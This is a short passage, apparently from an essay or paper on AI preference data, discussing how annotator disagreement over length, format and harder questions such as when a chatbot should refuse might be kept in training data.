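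Within these limits, a developer could still keep much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data. Length and format seem to be among the most common causes of split votes, and a mistake about either does little harm. Harder cases, such as whether a chatbot should refuse a request, are much less common, but no training method can settle them. Someone has to decide in advance which of those judgments the model may follow for the people who hold them and which it should only record.
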